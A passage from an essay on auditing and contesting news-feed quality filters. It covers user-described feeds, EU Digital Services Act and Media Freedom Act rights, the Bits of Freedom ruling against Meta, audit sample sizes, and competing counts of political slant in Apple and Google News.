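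*Bonsai* (2025) presents a research system that builds a feed from a user's description of what they want to see. A language model turns the description into a list of possible sources and criteria for including or excluding posts. The system then collects posts from those sources, and a model scores each one against the user's preferences. Users can see how the system finds, filters and ranks posts, so they can correct a criterion that doesn't match what they meant.

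A reader could ask for local reporting, including angry reporting, and no celebrity stories. None of the other methods comes as close to applying the reader's own standard. But nobody can describe every case in advance, and the model fills the gaps with its own preferences. If a reader asks for "important" news, for example, the model's standard still determines which stories count as important. Pagan and colleagues found that some of the model's preferences persisted whatever instructions they gave it.

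Researchers have also built feeds that rank Twitter posts by the values each user rated highly in a questionnaire (*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, 2025). They showed 141 people pairs of feeds and asked which had more content reflecting a given value. This tests whether people can recognise a value in a feed, not whether they would rather read that feed.

### How many readers change the settings

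If few people change the settings, the company's standard governs most readers, however many controls it offers. Little public evidence shows how many do. Fabbri (2026) reports in *Ineffective by design* that in August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for contractors to find out, among other things, how often users switch to a feed that doesn't use their personal data. Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use such controls if they get them.

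A 2024 YouGov poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland found 61% in favour of stopping platforms from using behavioural profiling by default, and 9% against. Campaign groups commissioned the poll, and one of them, People v. Big Tech, announced in its headline that 61% of "EU Citizens" held this view, although the poll covered only three countries. The poll measured stated preferences, and people might miss the personalised feed once it was gone.

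A low rate of switching from the default would be hard to interpret, because people who keep it may be content with it, may not know they can change it, or may have tried and given up. A company that hides a setting or keeps resetting it can't fairly cite low use as proof that readers don't want it.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, gives users some rights over recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what they see. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of these systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ordering information, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control "directly and easily accessible" from the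 part of the interface where the information is ordered.

Article 38 also requires very large platforms, those with over 45 million users in the EU, to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling (Prighter, *Article 38 Recommender systems*). Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Article 25 forbids designs that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

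These rules are of limited help with quality filters. A filter that removes the same articles for everyone needs no personal data, so a platform could keep it in the non-personalised feed that Article 38 requires. Article 27 requires platforms to explain why they suggest something, but not to show readers what they left out or offer a choice of quality standards. A chronological feed includes whatever the accounts a person follows have posted, including clickbait. The European Commission's *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online* (2025) is therefore too optimistic when it promises that with non-personalised feeds "you see only the content you want to interact with".

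Many news apps are probably outside these rules. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and spreads it to the public, whereas an aggregator like Otherweb collects articles itself. Article 19 of the *Digital Services Act* also exempts most micro and small enterprises from the section that contains Article 27.

#### Bits of Freedom against Meta

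An Amsterdam court issued the first ruling on these duties on 2 October 2025. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, had sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram switched users who had chosen the other feed back to the profiled one when they closed the app or moved to another section. The judges held that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. They ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choices and to make the setting easier to find in several parts of the apps.

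Meta argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them for most users by 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though around 4% had to wait until at least mid-March.

In March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) largely upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance at €100,000 a day. The judges didn't re-examine whether Meta had broken the law, because Meta had withdrawn that part of its appeal and planned to contest the point in separate proceedings. They rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that the small arrow for switching feeds on Instagram was too obscure. They didn't rule on its second complaint, that the alternative feed lacked essential functions, because the group had attached no claim to it. The second complaint matters because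 a company can discourage people from using a feed by making it worse, even if the setting is easy to find.

Meta appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in May 2026, and the court had not ruled by the end of July. Fabbri thinks a ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence how the rest of the EU applies Articles 27 and 38, while a ruling for Meta might let the company restore the old design in the Netherlands. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi also filed a complaint against YouTube under the same two articles (*DSA complaint Youtube*, 2026).

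## How to audit a news filter

Bits of Freedom could prove its complaint against Meta because anyone with a phone could watch the feed setting switch back. A complaint about excluded articles is much harder to prove because outsiders can record everything a news app shows but can rarely see what it removed. An article may also be missing for reasons unrelated to quality, for instance because the publisher never licensed it or the app showed another report of the same event.

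A full audit therefore needs the company's records. With those, auditors could test whether a filter removes more decent articles from some groups of outlets than from others:

1. Record the candidate pool and every exclusion, with the scores, the cut-off and the version of the model. List duplicates and unlicensed articles separately, since the quality filter never judged them.
2. Draw a random sample from both sides of the cut-off. A sample of exclusions alone shows how often an exclusion is wrong, but not how likely a decent article is to be excluded.
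3. Strip out the outlets' names and ask a politically and socially varied panel whether each article is acceptable.
4. Calculate the false-exclusion rate for each group of outlets. Report precision and miss rates too, because a filter can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.
5. Run identical articles through the filter under different outlets' names, since laboratory studies found that a name alone can change a model's choice.
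6. Repeat the audit after every update to the model, its instructions or the weights. Old articles show what the update changed, and new ones show how the filter handles what publishers write now.

Without the company's records, outsiders can approximate the candidate pool by collecting everything the publishers put out. This would have been feasible for Otherweb when it used about a hundred outlets. It is easier still for Meenan's news page, because the code is public, so anyone can run a copy and save what it drops.

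### How many articles an audit needs

Suppose a group of outlets published 10,000 articles, and the filter excluded 2,000 and kept 8,000. The auditors draw 400 from each group. The panel accepts 160 of the excluded articles (40%) and 360 of the kept articles (90%). Scaled to the whole pool, this means the filter excluded 800 acceptable articles and kept 7,200. The false-exclusion rate is therefore 800 out of 8,000 acceptable articles, or 10%. Auditors who forgot to scale up would divide 160 by 520 and report 31%, because excluded articles make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the pool.

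To compare two groups of outlets, auditors need enough articles to distinguish a real difference from luck. If the true false-exclusion rates are p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of acceptable articles needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an audit of an even-handed filter would falsely report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the audit would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. For rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 acceptable articles per group. If the panel accepts four articles in five, the auditors need to start with about 850 per group. Telling 10% from 12% would take about 3,800 acceptable articles per group.

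The formula assumes a simple random sample. Drawing equal numbers of articles from above and below the cut-off can be more efficient, and in the earlier example it gives a margin of error about half that of a simple random sample of 800 articles. But a filter tends to treat articles from the same outlet alike, so 680 articles from five sites are weaker evidence of how it treats a whole political side than 680 from a hundred sites. Auditors should probably run a small pilot before they choose a sample size.

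### The panel sets the standard

This audit uses a panel's judgments as the benchmark, so whoever chooses the panel sets the standard. This is true even of a "varied" panel, because someone still has to decide which differences between people matter and whether a bare majority is enough to make an article acceptable.

In the invented example below, a filter judged 500 articles from left-leaning outlets and 500 from right-leaning ones, and three panels reviewed all of them. Each cell shows how many of the articles that the panel found acceptable were excluded by the filter.

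| Panel | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Professional editors | 40 of 400 (10%) | 32 of 320 (10%) |
| Left-leaning readers | 50 of 420 (12%) | 20 of 280 (7%) |
| Right-leaning readers | 24 of 340 (7%) | 84 of 420 (20%) |

The filter made the same exclusions in every row. It is even-handed by the editors' standard, but by the right-leaning readers' standard it is almost three times as likely to exclude a decent article from the right as one from the left. Merging the panels' results into a single figure would hide this disagreement. It is better to publish each panel's results separately, along with how the auditors recruited the panel and what they asked it.

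Auditors should also report how many of the excluded articles every panel accepted. A company would find these exclusions the hardest to defend, because people from every political group represented consider them mistakes. The articles on which the panels disagree still matter, but for those the company has to argue for a standard and can't just promise to fix an error.

Hiding the outlet's name works only partly, since a regular reader of the Daily Mail may recognise its style. Auditors can ask panellists to guess the outlet after judging the article, then check whether those who guessed correctly judged it differently from the others.

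### Apple News in 2019

The best-documented audit of a large news app did not use the company's records. In *Auditing News Curation Systems*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019) studied two sections of Apple News: Top Stories, which Apple's editors picked, and Trending Stories, which an algorithm picked. They first checked whether different users saw different stories, because if everyone saw the same ones, a single phone would be enough to record what all users saw.

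Researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk $4 each to take a screenshot of Trending Stories exactly on the hour, and compared the headlines with those on a simulated iPhone that had no user history. Of 83 usable screenshots, 74 matched the simulated phone and 9 contained one headline that the phone didn't show. All nine headlines had been on the phone's list just before it last changed, so a short delay explains them better than personalisation does. The researchers also set a simulated phone's location to each of the 50 state capitals, and it always showed the same stories as a simulated phone set to Apple's headquarters.

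A single simulated phone then collected 3,144 Trending Stories, chosen by an algorithm, and 1,268 Top Stories, chosen by editors, over 62 days. Three outlets supplied 45.2% of the Trending Stories, and CNN alone supplied 16.1%. The three most common outlets in Top Stories supplied 23.7%, so at Apple, at least in 2019, the editors spread their choices among outlets more evenly than the algorithm did. The algorithm favoured celebrities and odd events, while the editors favoured policy and foreign news.

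This is careful evidence about what Apple showed, but Bandy and Diakopoulos could not see the 100 to 200 pitches a day that the editors were choosing from. An earlier count, reported in Columbia Journalism Review, found that only 14 of 390 articles recommended in Apple's American newsletters came from regionally focused newsrooms, but it did not cover the pitches either. Without them, nobody outside Apple can tell whether its editors turned down good regional stories or received few of them.

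Google News also concentrated its recommendations on a few outlets. In an audit that The Conversation describes, the New York Times, CNN, Politico, the Washington Post and HuffPost supplied 49% of them. Bandy and Diakopoulos, who cite the same research, add that users with different politics got very similar news. According to The Conversation, Google favoured outlets that do original reporting, publish a lot, react quickly and have large staffs. These criteria aren't political, but they seem to put openly partisan right-wing commentary at a disadvantage.

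### Counting outlets in 2026

The most publicised recent counts come from the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative advocacy group set up to document liberal bias in the media. Its researchers check the top 20 stories in each app at about 8:30 a.m. Eastern time every day and label each story with its outlet's AllSides bias rating. *60 to 1* (Moon and Morris, 2026) reports that in the first full year, Apple News showed 4,832 stories from left-leaning outlets and 81 from right-leaning ones. On Google News, 239 of the 6,317 stories from rated outlets, or about 4%, came from right-leaning ones.

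NewsBusters' *Election Interference?* (2026), published on the MRC's own site, combines articles from Apple News, Google News, MSN and Yahoo News from November 2025 to early September 2026. Right-leaning outlets supplied 1,153 of the 21,096 rated articles. Apple and Google together had only 320 articles from right-leaning outlets in a whole year, so most of the 1,153 must have come from MSN and Yahoo.

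AllSides made its own two-week counts, including those in *Apple News Continues to Show Left-Wing Bias* (2026), *Google News Bias in 2026* (2026) and *How Biased is Bing News?* (2026). The New York Post story *Not just Apple News* (2026) also gives AllSides' figures for Yahoo.

| App | Count | Articles | From left-leaning outlets | From right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple News | Moon and Morris | 6,849 | 71% | 1% |
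| Apple News | AllSides | 166 | 50% | 2% |
| Google News | AllSides | 218 | 73% | 1% |
| Bing News | AllSides | 177 | 72% | 5% |
| Yahoo News | AllSides, in *Not just Apple News* | 140 | 53% | 2% |
| Four apps together | NewsBusters | 21,096 | 68% | 5% |

The MRC and AllSides sampled different hours and sections, and both found very few articles from right-leaning outlets. The MRC says Apple News is the most one-sided app, while AllSides says Google News is. The MRC's percentages leave out unrated outlets such as BuzzFeed, which was one of the most common sources in AllSides' count of Apple News, so their figures for Apple News aren't directly comparable.

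#### What the companies answer

Apple told the New York Post that readership, not its editors, determines what appears in Trending Stories. AllSides says that editors pick both Trending Stories and Top Stories, and that blocking an outlet affects neither section. Bandy and Diakopoulos support Apple, since they described Trending Stories as algorithmic and found that it dropped outlets a user had blocked. But Apple's reply makes its editors look worse. In AllSides' count, right-leaning outlets supplied 5% of Trending Stories and 0% of Top Stories, so the few right-leaning articles came from the algorithm.

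A Google spokesperson told the Post that the AllSides study used "arbitrary ratings and a tiny two-week snapshot" and ignored personalisation. The sample is small enough, at 218 articles, that the 73% figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the reported rise from 66% the year before could be chance. AllSides also warns that its outlet ratings change over time. But a small sample can't explain why so few articles came from the right, and the MRC's much longer count gives a similar result. On personalisation, AllSides says the sections it chose are the same for all users. Weinzierl and Mastrine's full report on Google News for AllSides lists every article in an appendix, so anyone can relabel the articles and count again.

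In Straight Arrow News' *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories*, Google raised a similar objection to the MRC's work. It said the researchers used one account and looked once a day, although the feed updates constantly and varies with the reader's interests and location. Dan Schneider of the MRC compared the method to a weekly blood test and said that checking at other times had made no meaningful difference. His reply addresses timing but not location or personal interests. The older finding that Google News recommended much the same stories to everyone supports the MRC's position, but Google may have changed the product since.

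Both counts share a weakness in their ratings, because the MRC uses AllSides' labels. Tani (2026), in *Apple News’ political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure*, objects that the Wall Street Journal counts as centrist although its opinion pages lean right. In January 2026 the MRC counted 620 Apple News stories, including 440 from the left, none from the right and 54 from the Journal, according to Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources*. Counting all 54 Journal stories as right-leaning would raise the right's share from zero to 9%, still far below the left's 71%.

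The labels also describe outlets, not articles. The right-leaning stories the MRC found on Apple News in February included Fox News reports on colon cancer and a delayed NASA launch. A feed could meet any quota for right-leaning outlets with stories like these and still show readers no conservative views.

#### Bias, supply or licensing

A count of the stories that appeared can't establish the MRC's conclusion that the apps suppress the right. Apple News showed about 60 stories from the left for each one from the right. If left-leaning outlets had offered Apple 60 times as many suitable stories, stories from both sides would have had the same chance of selection. If they had offered five times as many, a left-leaning story would have been 12 times as likely to appear as a right-leaning one. To choose between these explanations, an auditor needs to know how many stories each outlet published,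 how many of them Apple could use, and how many covered events that an editor would consider top news.

Licensing and technical rules narrow the pool of articles before anyone judges quality. In 2019 Apple's editors featured only articles in the company's own format. Tani reports that the Daily Mail complained to British regulators that Apple had "arbitrarily" kept it out of Apple News in the UK several times since 2022, and that Apple then reversed the decision. Before the reversal, an auditor counting stories there would have found none from the Mail and might have blamed the editors' taste. In the United States, Apple's partners include The Daily Wire, National Review and The Free Press, so a lack of conservative partners can't be the whole explanation.

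In NewsBusters' *92 to 16* (2026), the MRC tried to account for reader demand. It took the 50 most visited news sites in the United States, removed aggregators and unrated sites, and checked which of the rest were among the 50 outlets that four apps promoted most in April. Those 50 outlets included 23 of the 25 left-leaning sites, 6 of the 8 centrist ones and 1 of the 6 right-leaning ones. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. But visits measure readership, not the supply of stories, and the MRC argues that promotion by the apps increases the left-leaning sites' traffic. The right-leaning group also includes Breitbart, Newsmax and The Gateway Pundit, which a filter might exclude for poor reliability. That explanation is weaker for the New York Post, which NewsGuard rates much higher than Newsmax.

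An older analysis, The Economist's *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics*, went further by predicting how often Google would link to each outlet, based on the outlet's popularity, how often it covered each topic, its accuracy ratings, its Pulitzer prizes and the public's trust in it. Left-leaning sites got about as many links as predicted, and Fox News got more. This is the right kind of comparison because it measures Google's results against an estimate of what an impartial system would have shown. But if fact-checkers and prize juries underrate conservative outlets, the prediction has the same bias, and Google could share that bias and still pass the test. The Economist says its study doesn't prove Google impartial.

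The same ambiguity affects NewsBusters' *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings*, a Media Research Center (MRC) study from October 2026. The MRC treats the apps' preference for highly rated outlets as more evidence of an anti-conservative agenda, but apps that selected only for reliability would also favor those outlets.

The timing of one change at Apple reveals more than the totals. Apple's top stories had included nothing from a right-leaning outlet since 5 November 2025, according to Wakerell-Cruz. On 11 February 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, sent Apple a warning letter about the app's story selection. A right-leaning story appeared two days later, and there were eight by the end of the month, seven of them from Fox News (NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion*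 (2026) lists all their subjects). Fox News had presumably published suitable stories before then, so the earlier absence was probably a choice. This is still only one coincidence in time, and the share of right-leaning stories fell below 1% again in March.

Weinzierl and Mastrine report that only 29% of the 280 articles AllSides counted on SmartNews, a rival aggregator, came from the left. An app can therefore put together a very different mix from the American news available, so supply alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of 60 to 1. It remains unclear whether Apple's editors select by politics, reputation for accuracy, type of article or business relationship. A blind panel could help answer that if Apple released a record of what its editors had turned down.

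In July 2026 the MRC also listed critical stories about Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, that it said Apple and Google had kept out of their apps' top 20. It named 104 from right-leaning outlets and 13 from left-leaning ones. This is closer to recording a candidate pool, but it includes only critical stories about one candidate. The top 20 has to cover the whole country's news, so most stories about a state primary will be missing. A fair test would also count the missing stories that were favourable to El-Sayed or critical of the rival candidate. Straight Arrow News notes that the MRC didn't show that either company had reviewed and declined any of the stories.

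### Otherweb's open models and its reward

Unlike Apple and Google, Otherweb has published many of its classifiers, which removes the main obstacle to auditing them from outside. Anyone can run an article through them, including one that the app excluded. An auditor can also change "Republicans" to "Democrats" in a headline and see whether the clickbait score changes.

Besides the published files, an auditor needs the weights, the cut-offs and the unpublished feed algorithm to know what a reader would have seen. The published files may also be out of date. The company uploaded *distilroberta-clickbait* in February 2022, before the app opened, and the model's history lists only changes to its description and licence after that. Unless the company states which version is running, an outsider who tests that file may be testing a model that the app no longer uses.

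Fink also offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove political bias in the models. He told Reimagining the Internet that he would gladly pay because he would learn about a bug, and that the company had balanced its data sets and annotators. The offer is a sign of good faith, and a small flaw, such as a score that changes with a party's name, would be easy to find. But even if nobody has ever collected the money, the offer is weak evidence that the filter is unbiased.

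One reason is cost. An audit needs about 1,700 articles to distinguish a 10% false-exclusion rate from a 15% one. If three people each spend five minutes on every article, the work takes 425 hours and costs over $3,000 even at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, so nobody would do it for the reward alone.

The other reason is that Fink didn't define political bias when he described the offer. In the example with three panels, a conservative could cite the 20% and 7% as proof, and the company could answer with the editors' 10% and 10%. To make the offer a real test, the company would have to name the panel, the measure and how large a difference counts as bias, and let someone else decide whether a claim succeeds.

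Using politically balanced annotators doesn't settle whose standard a news filter applies either. Otherweb dropped inconclusive examples from its training data, and those probably included articles on which left and right disagreed.

### Audits and data access under EU law

Articles 37 and 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act can give outsiders access to records that companies would otherwise keep private, but they apply only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. The Commission's first list, from April 2023, included Facebook, Instagram, Twitter (now X), YouTube, Google Search, Bing and Apple's App Store, but not Apple News or Google News. Otherweb and Meenan's page are far too small to be designated.

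Article 37 requires each designated company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and to its premises. It chooses the auditors, but the law bars any whose fee depends on the result or who recently sold the company related services. The auditors check whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including those on recommender systems and a duty to assess risks to media pluralism and elections.

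Companies published the first reports in late 2024. The auditors grade compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. These grades help show whether a company obeys the law, but not whether its filter treats publishers fairly. A platform could get a positive grade on Article 27 by describing its quality filter clearly, even if the filter excluded 15% of one side's decent articles and 10% of the other's. An auditor might look into this difference as part of the risk assessment, but the Act doesn't require anyone to measure false exclusions by group.

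Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data. They can ask for data that is public on the platform, which makes it easier to count what a feed shows but doesn't show what the feed removed. Or they can apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public. To apply, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, study systemic risks in the EU, and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to amend the request if the data would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, and it may well make that claim about its weights and cut-offs.

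The detailed rules for non-public data took effect only on 29 October 2025, and early enforcement concerned public data. That October, the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access. These decisions concern researchers' access to data, not whether any feed is biased. To audit a quality filter, researchers would need to use the route for non-public data. They should ask for a random sample of the articles the system considered, with the score, outlet, model version and final decision for each.

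## How readers and publishers can contest a decision

An audit can show that a filter excludes one decent article in ten, but someone has to contest the decision to get an article back in the feed. They must learn that the filter excluded it, get a reason and challenge the decision. A person with the authority to change the decision must then consider the challenge. The correction also has to carry over to later decisions, or the filter will repeat the mistake.

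Suppose the Millbrook Ledger, the invented local site with two reporters, reveals that the town council gave a road contract to a councillor's brother. The report is accurate, and no other outlet has the story. It quotes a furious resident at length. A news app collects the report from the Ledger's website, mistakes the resident's anger for the reporter's and excludes the report as too subjective.

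### Where the reader and the publisher get stuck

A Millbrook reader who gets her news from the app can't begin to contest the filter's decision, because she sees no sign that the report exists. Feedback buttons usually sit beside articles on the screen, so she can use them to complain about an article the filter should have removed, but not about one it removed wrongly. If a neighbour tells her about the contract and she searches the app without finding the report, she still can't tell whether the filter rejected it or the app never collects articles from the Ledger.

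Email programs deal with a similar problem by keeping a spam folder. A news app could list the articles it excluded, with the scores it has already calculated for them. Few people would read the whole list, but a reader could search it for "Millbrook" and click "not junk" on any article that should not have been excluded.

The Ledger's editor can get a little further by installing the app and noticing that the report is missing. The site's traffic may not drop noticeably if the app never sent it many visitors. Getting a reason is harder, because the Ledger has no contract with the app's company, which can ignore the request. If the company does reply, a subjectivity score won't help much, because the editor needs to know which passage caused it to point out that the resident was speaking. Even if an employee agrees and restores the report, the Ledger's next report with an angry quotation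 will go through the same classifier.

### What NewsGuard, Google and Apple offer publishers

The editor would have a clearer way to contest the decision if the app had excluded the Ledger because of its NewsGuard score. NewsGuard asks a publisher for comment before it publishes a failing score. Afterwards, it accepts longer complaints, publishes them and links to them from the site's label. According to NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings*, readers and publishers can report factual errors, and a publisher that has changed its practices can ask for a new review.

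Many publishers have raised their scores this way. NewsGuard's *More Than 2,100 Websites Improve their Journalism Trust Practices* (2022) counts 2,141 of the 8,414 sites rated by then, or 25.4%. One left-leaning newsletter gained 25 points before NewsGuard published its label by disclosing its owner and its progressive point of view and adding biographies of its writers. These changes concern three criteria worth 25 points in total, so the newsletter apparently gained them all without changing how it gathered news. Nieman Lab described an earlier batch of improvements as sites having "tweaked their online presence with some extra info". But some changes affected what readers learned. A French health site, for instance, added a note to its homeopathy stories saying that the underlying science is not proven.

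The 25.4% figure covers publishers that moved towards NewsGuard's standard, not cases in which NewsGuard changed its mind. NewsGuard does admit errors, and Nieman Lab quotes it as saying of one rating, "We made a mistake". But its own editors and chief executives decide whether to change a rating. A publisher that thinks the number of corrections is a poor test of accuracy can get its objection published beside the score but can't appeal to anyone outside the company. If NewsGuard raises a score, readers won't see the change until the app updates its copy of the ratings.

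#### Google's review requests

Google's *Manual actions report* shows publishers when a human reviewer has found that their pages break its spam policies. Google ranks these pages lower or omits them from search results, "without any visual indication to the user". The publisher gets a description of the problem and the pattern of affected addresses, and can request a review once it has fixed every affected page. Most reviews take several days or weeks, and Google emails the publisher when the review is complete.

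Google's process covers three of the steps fairly well, because the publisher learns of the decision, gets a reason and can reach someone who can reverse it. However, Google assumes in its advice on writing a good request that the publisher was at fault. It tells publishers to explain the quality issue on their site, describe how they fixed it and document the results. A publisher that believes the reviewer misread an article has no obvious place to say so.

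Google has similar penalties for Google News and Discover. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Quickly Processing Discover & Google News Manual Actions* (2022) reports that some publishers had their penalties lifted within weeks in early 2022 after making changes and requesting a review, though it relies on one consultant's observations. For one kind of violation, the instructions it quotes require new editorial guidelines and "an editorial board with a history of improved practices". The Ledger has only two reporters and would struggle to provide such a board.

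The bigger gap is that a publisher can't file a reconsideration request against an algorithmic demotion, as Search Engine Journal explains, and Google finds and removes most spam automatically. If a classifier had demoted the Ledger's report, the editor would have received no notice and no form to contest the decision.

#### Apple's channels

Apple may ask publishers about their editorial mission and review process. Apple's *Change your editorial information in News Publisher* says the company uses the answers only to evaluate the publisher's channel, which is the outlet's presence in the app. The form described in Apple's *News Content Dispute* is for people who believe an article breaks the law, for example by defaming them or infringing their copyright. It can help someone get an article taken down, but it doesn't mention articles that Apple left out.

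By their own accounts, two conservative outlets did not know which articles had led Apple to remove their channels. Apple told LifeSite that its content "shows intolerance towards a specific group" but named neither the group nor any article, according to a statement that the anti-abortion group Live Action reprinted. The Western Journal learned that it had broken a guideline against views "overwhelmingly rejected by the scientific community", but not which articles had broken it, TheBlaze reported. Although both removals concerned Apple's content rules rather than a quality score, a publisher can't properly answer a charge like this without knowing which article it refers to. The Daily Mail did get Apple to reverse a decision in Britain, but only after complaining to regulators.

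### What EU law gives publishers

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some publishers a right to the steps that these companies offer voluntarily. Suppose Millbrook is in Ireland, the Ledger also posted its report on Facebook, and Facebook demoted the report for breaking its terms.

Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires Facebook to give the Ledger "a clear and specific statement of reasons" by the time the demotion starts. In the statement, Facebook must give the facts behind the decision, disclose whether software made or prompted it, identify the term that the post broke and explain how to seek redress. The duty covers removals and demotions, but only those made because the company considers the content illegal or against its terms.

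Article 20 then gives the Ledger at least six months to complain to Facebook, free of charge. Facebook must reverse the decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds, and it can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Under Article 21, the Ledger can also go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and users pay nothing or a nominal fee. The body's decision doesn't bind Facebook, but the Ledger may go to court at any stage.

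#### Apps that pick articles from the web

These rights probably don't apply to the app that first excluded the report. Like the Act's rules on recommender systems, they cover only hosts, which are services that store information at a user's request, and the Ledger never asked the app to store anything.

An app where publishers upload articles themselves looks more like a host. If Apple removed a publisher's channel in an EU country for breaking its guidelines, the publisher would have a good argument that Article 17 applies, and a one-line reason that didn't identify a news article would probably fall short. A small company would also have to give reasons, because the exemption for micro and small enterprises covers Articles 20 and 21 but not Article 17.

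Even on Facebook, the Ledger's rights depend on how the company describes what it did. If Facebook says the report broke a rule against clickbait in its terms, the Ledger can complain. If Facebook says it ranked the report lower because other posts were likely to interest people more, it has not accused the Ledger of breaking a rule, and the complaint rights probably don't apply. A company may therefore be able to avoid complaints by handling quality through ranking instead of rules.

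#### Whether a reader may complain

The Act defines a user, or "recipient of the service", broadly enough to include someone who only reads. But platforms must give reasons to "affected" recipients, the six months for complaints start when a recipient learns of the decision, and Article 21 covers recipients "addressed by" it. A reader who missed the Ledger's post could argue that the demotion affected her, though the wording seems to favour the person who posted it.

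The law lets a reader who reports a post challenge the platform's decision to leave it up, but apparently gives readers no way to complain that a platform removed too much. Like feedback buttons, this imbalance pushes companies towards stricter filters.

#### The European Media Freedom Act

News publishers have had additional protection on very large platforms since 8 August 2025, under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a publisher first declares to the platform, among other things, that it is editorially independent of governments and political parties, answers to a media regulator or a recognised self-regulatory body such as a press council, and doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control.

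If the platform then intends to remove or restrict the publisher's content for breaking its terms, it must send its reasons before it acts and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. Article 18 keeps the Ledger's post visible while the editor replies, whereas under the Digital Services Act alone the post could lose its audience before the editor had finished writing a complaint. The platform must also prioritize publishers' complaints and discuss the problem in good faith with any publisher it has repeatedly restricted without sufficient grounds.

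Platforms can still remove a publisher's content after following the Article 18 procedure, according to *European Media Freedom Act*, a guide from Luxembourg's media regulator, ALIA. They can also skip the advance notice when they act against illegal content or meet their duties to protect minors and reduce systemic risks. A platform that treats a report as disinformation might rely on the exception for systemic risks.

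The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) are meant to stop platforms from undermining the right at the declaration stage. A platform should not reject a declaration because it dislikes the publisher's content or because the publisher attached no supporting documents, and it should provide a human contact. The EBU, the public broadcasters' association, welcomed the guidelines as a useful tool in *Commission guides Big Tech through EMFA* (2026). But the guidelines apply Article 18 only to very large platforms "storing and disseminating" media content, so an app like Otherweb is not covered.

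| What happened to the Ledger's report | Rights under the Digital Services Act | Advance notice under the Media Freedom Act |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook demoted the Ledger's post for breaking its terms | Reasons, complaint and outside review | Yes, if the Ledger has submitted a declaration |
| Facebook ranked other posts higher | Probably none | Probably not |
| A small app removed an article that the Ledger had uploaded, for breaking its terms | Reasons only | No |
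| An app found the article on the web and excluded it | Probably none | No |

### What happens to appeals

Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions with the platforms themselves, so about 30% of complaints succeeded.

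Far fewer disputes reach dispute bodies outside the companies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies examined just over 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of them, Stieffatre reported for the news service Agence Europe. Nearly all corrections therefore come from companies reconsidering their own decisions. The totals cover everything from nudity to fraud, so they don't show how often a news publisher wins.

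The fullest figures come from Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Ireland that covers six social networks. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) counts nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 from April 2025 to March 2026, of which about 12,400 fell within the Centre's scope. The Centre made 10,285 decisions in that year, and 88% went against the platform.

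That percentage is misleading because the centre saw the disputed content in only 2,907 cases. When a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default, and it did so 7,378 times. In the cases it could examine, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

| What the user disputed | Share decided by default | Decisions after review | Centre disagreed with the platform after review |
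|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of an account | Nearly all | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removal of content | About two-thirds | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Leaving content up | About a third | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The 52% suggests that a user with a plausible complaint has a fair chance if someone looks at it. It is not an estimate of how often platforms wrongly remove content, because people are more likely to dispute decisions that look wrong, and a platform may find it easier to send content in some cases than in others.

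The Ledger might do worse than that. The centre agreed with the platform in all 12 cases where it reviewed content removed as misinformation, the category closest to a judgment about news. Twelve cases are too few to prove much, but they give no sign that platforms are careless in this area. The centre didn't accept disputes about demotion until March 2026, so its figures don't yet show how those disputes turn out.

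#### Winning without getting the post back

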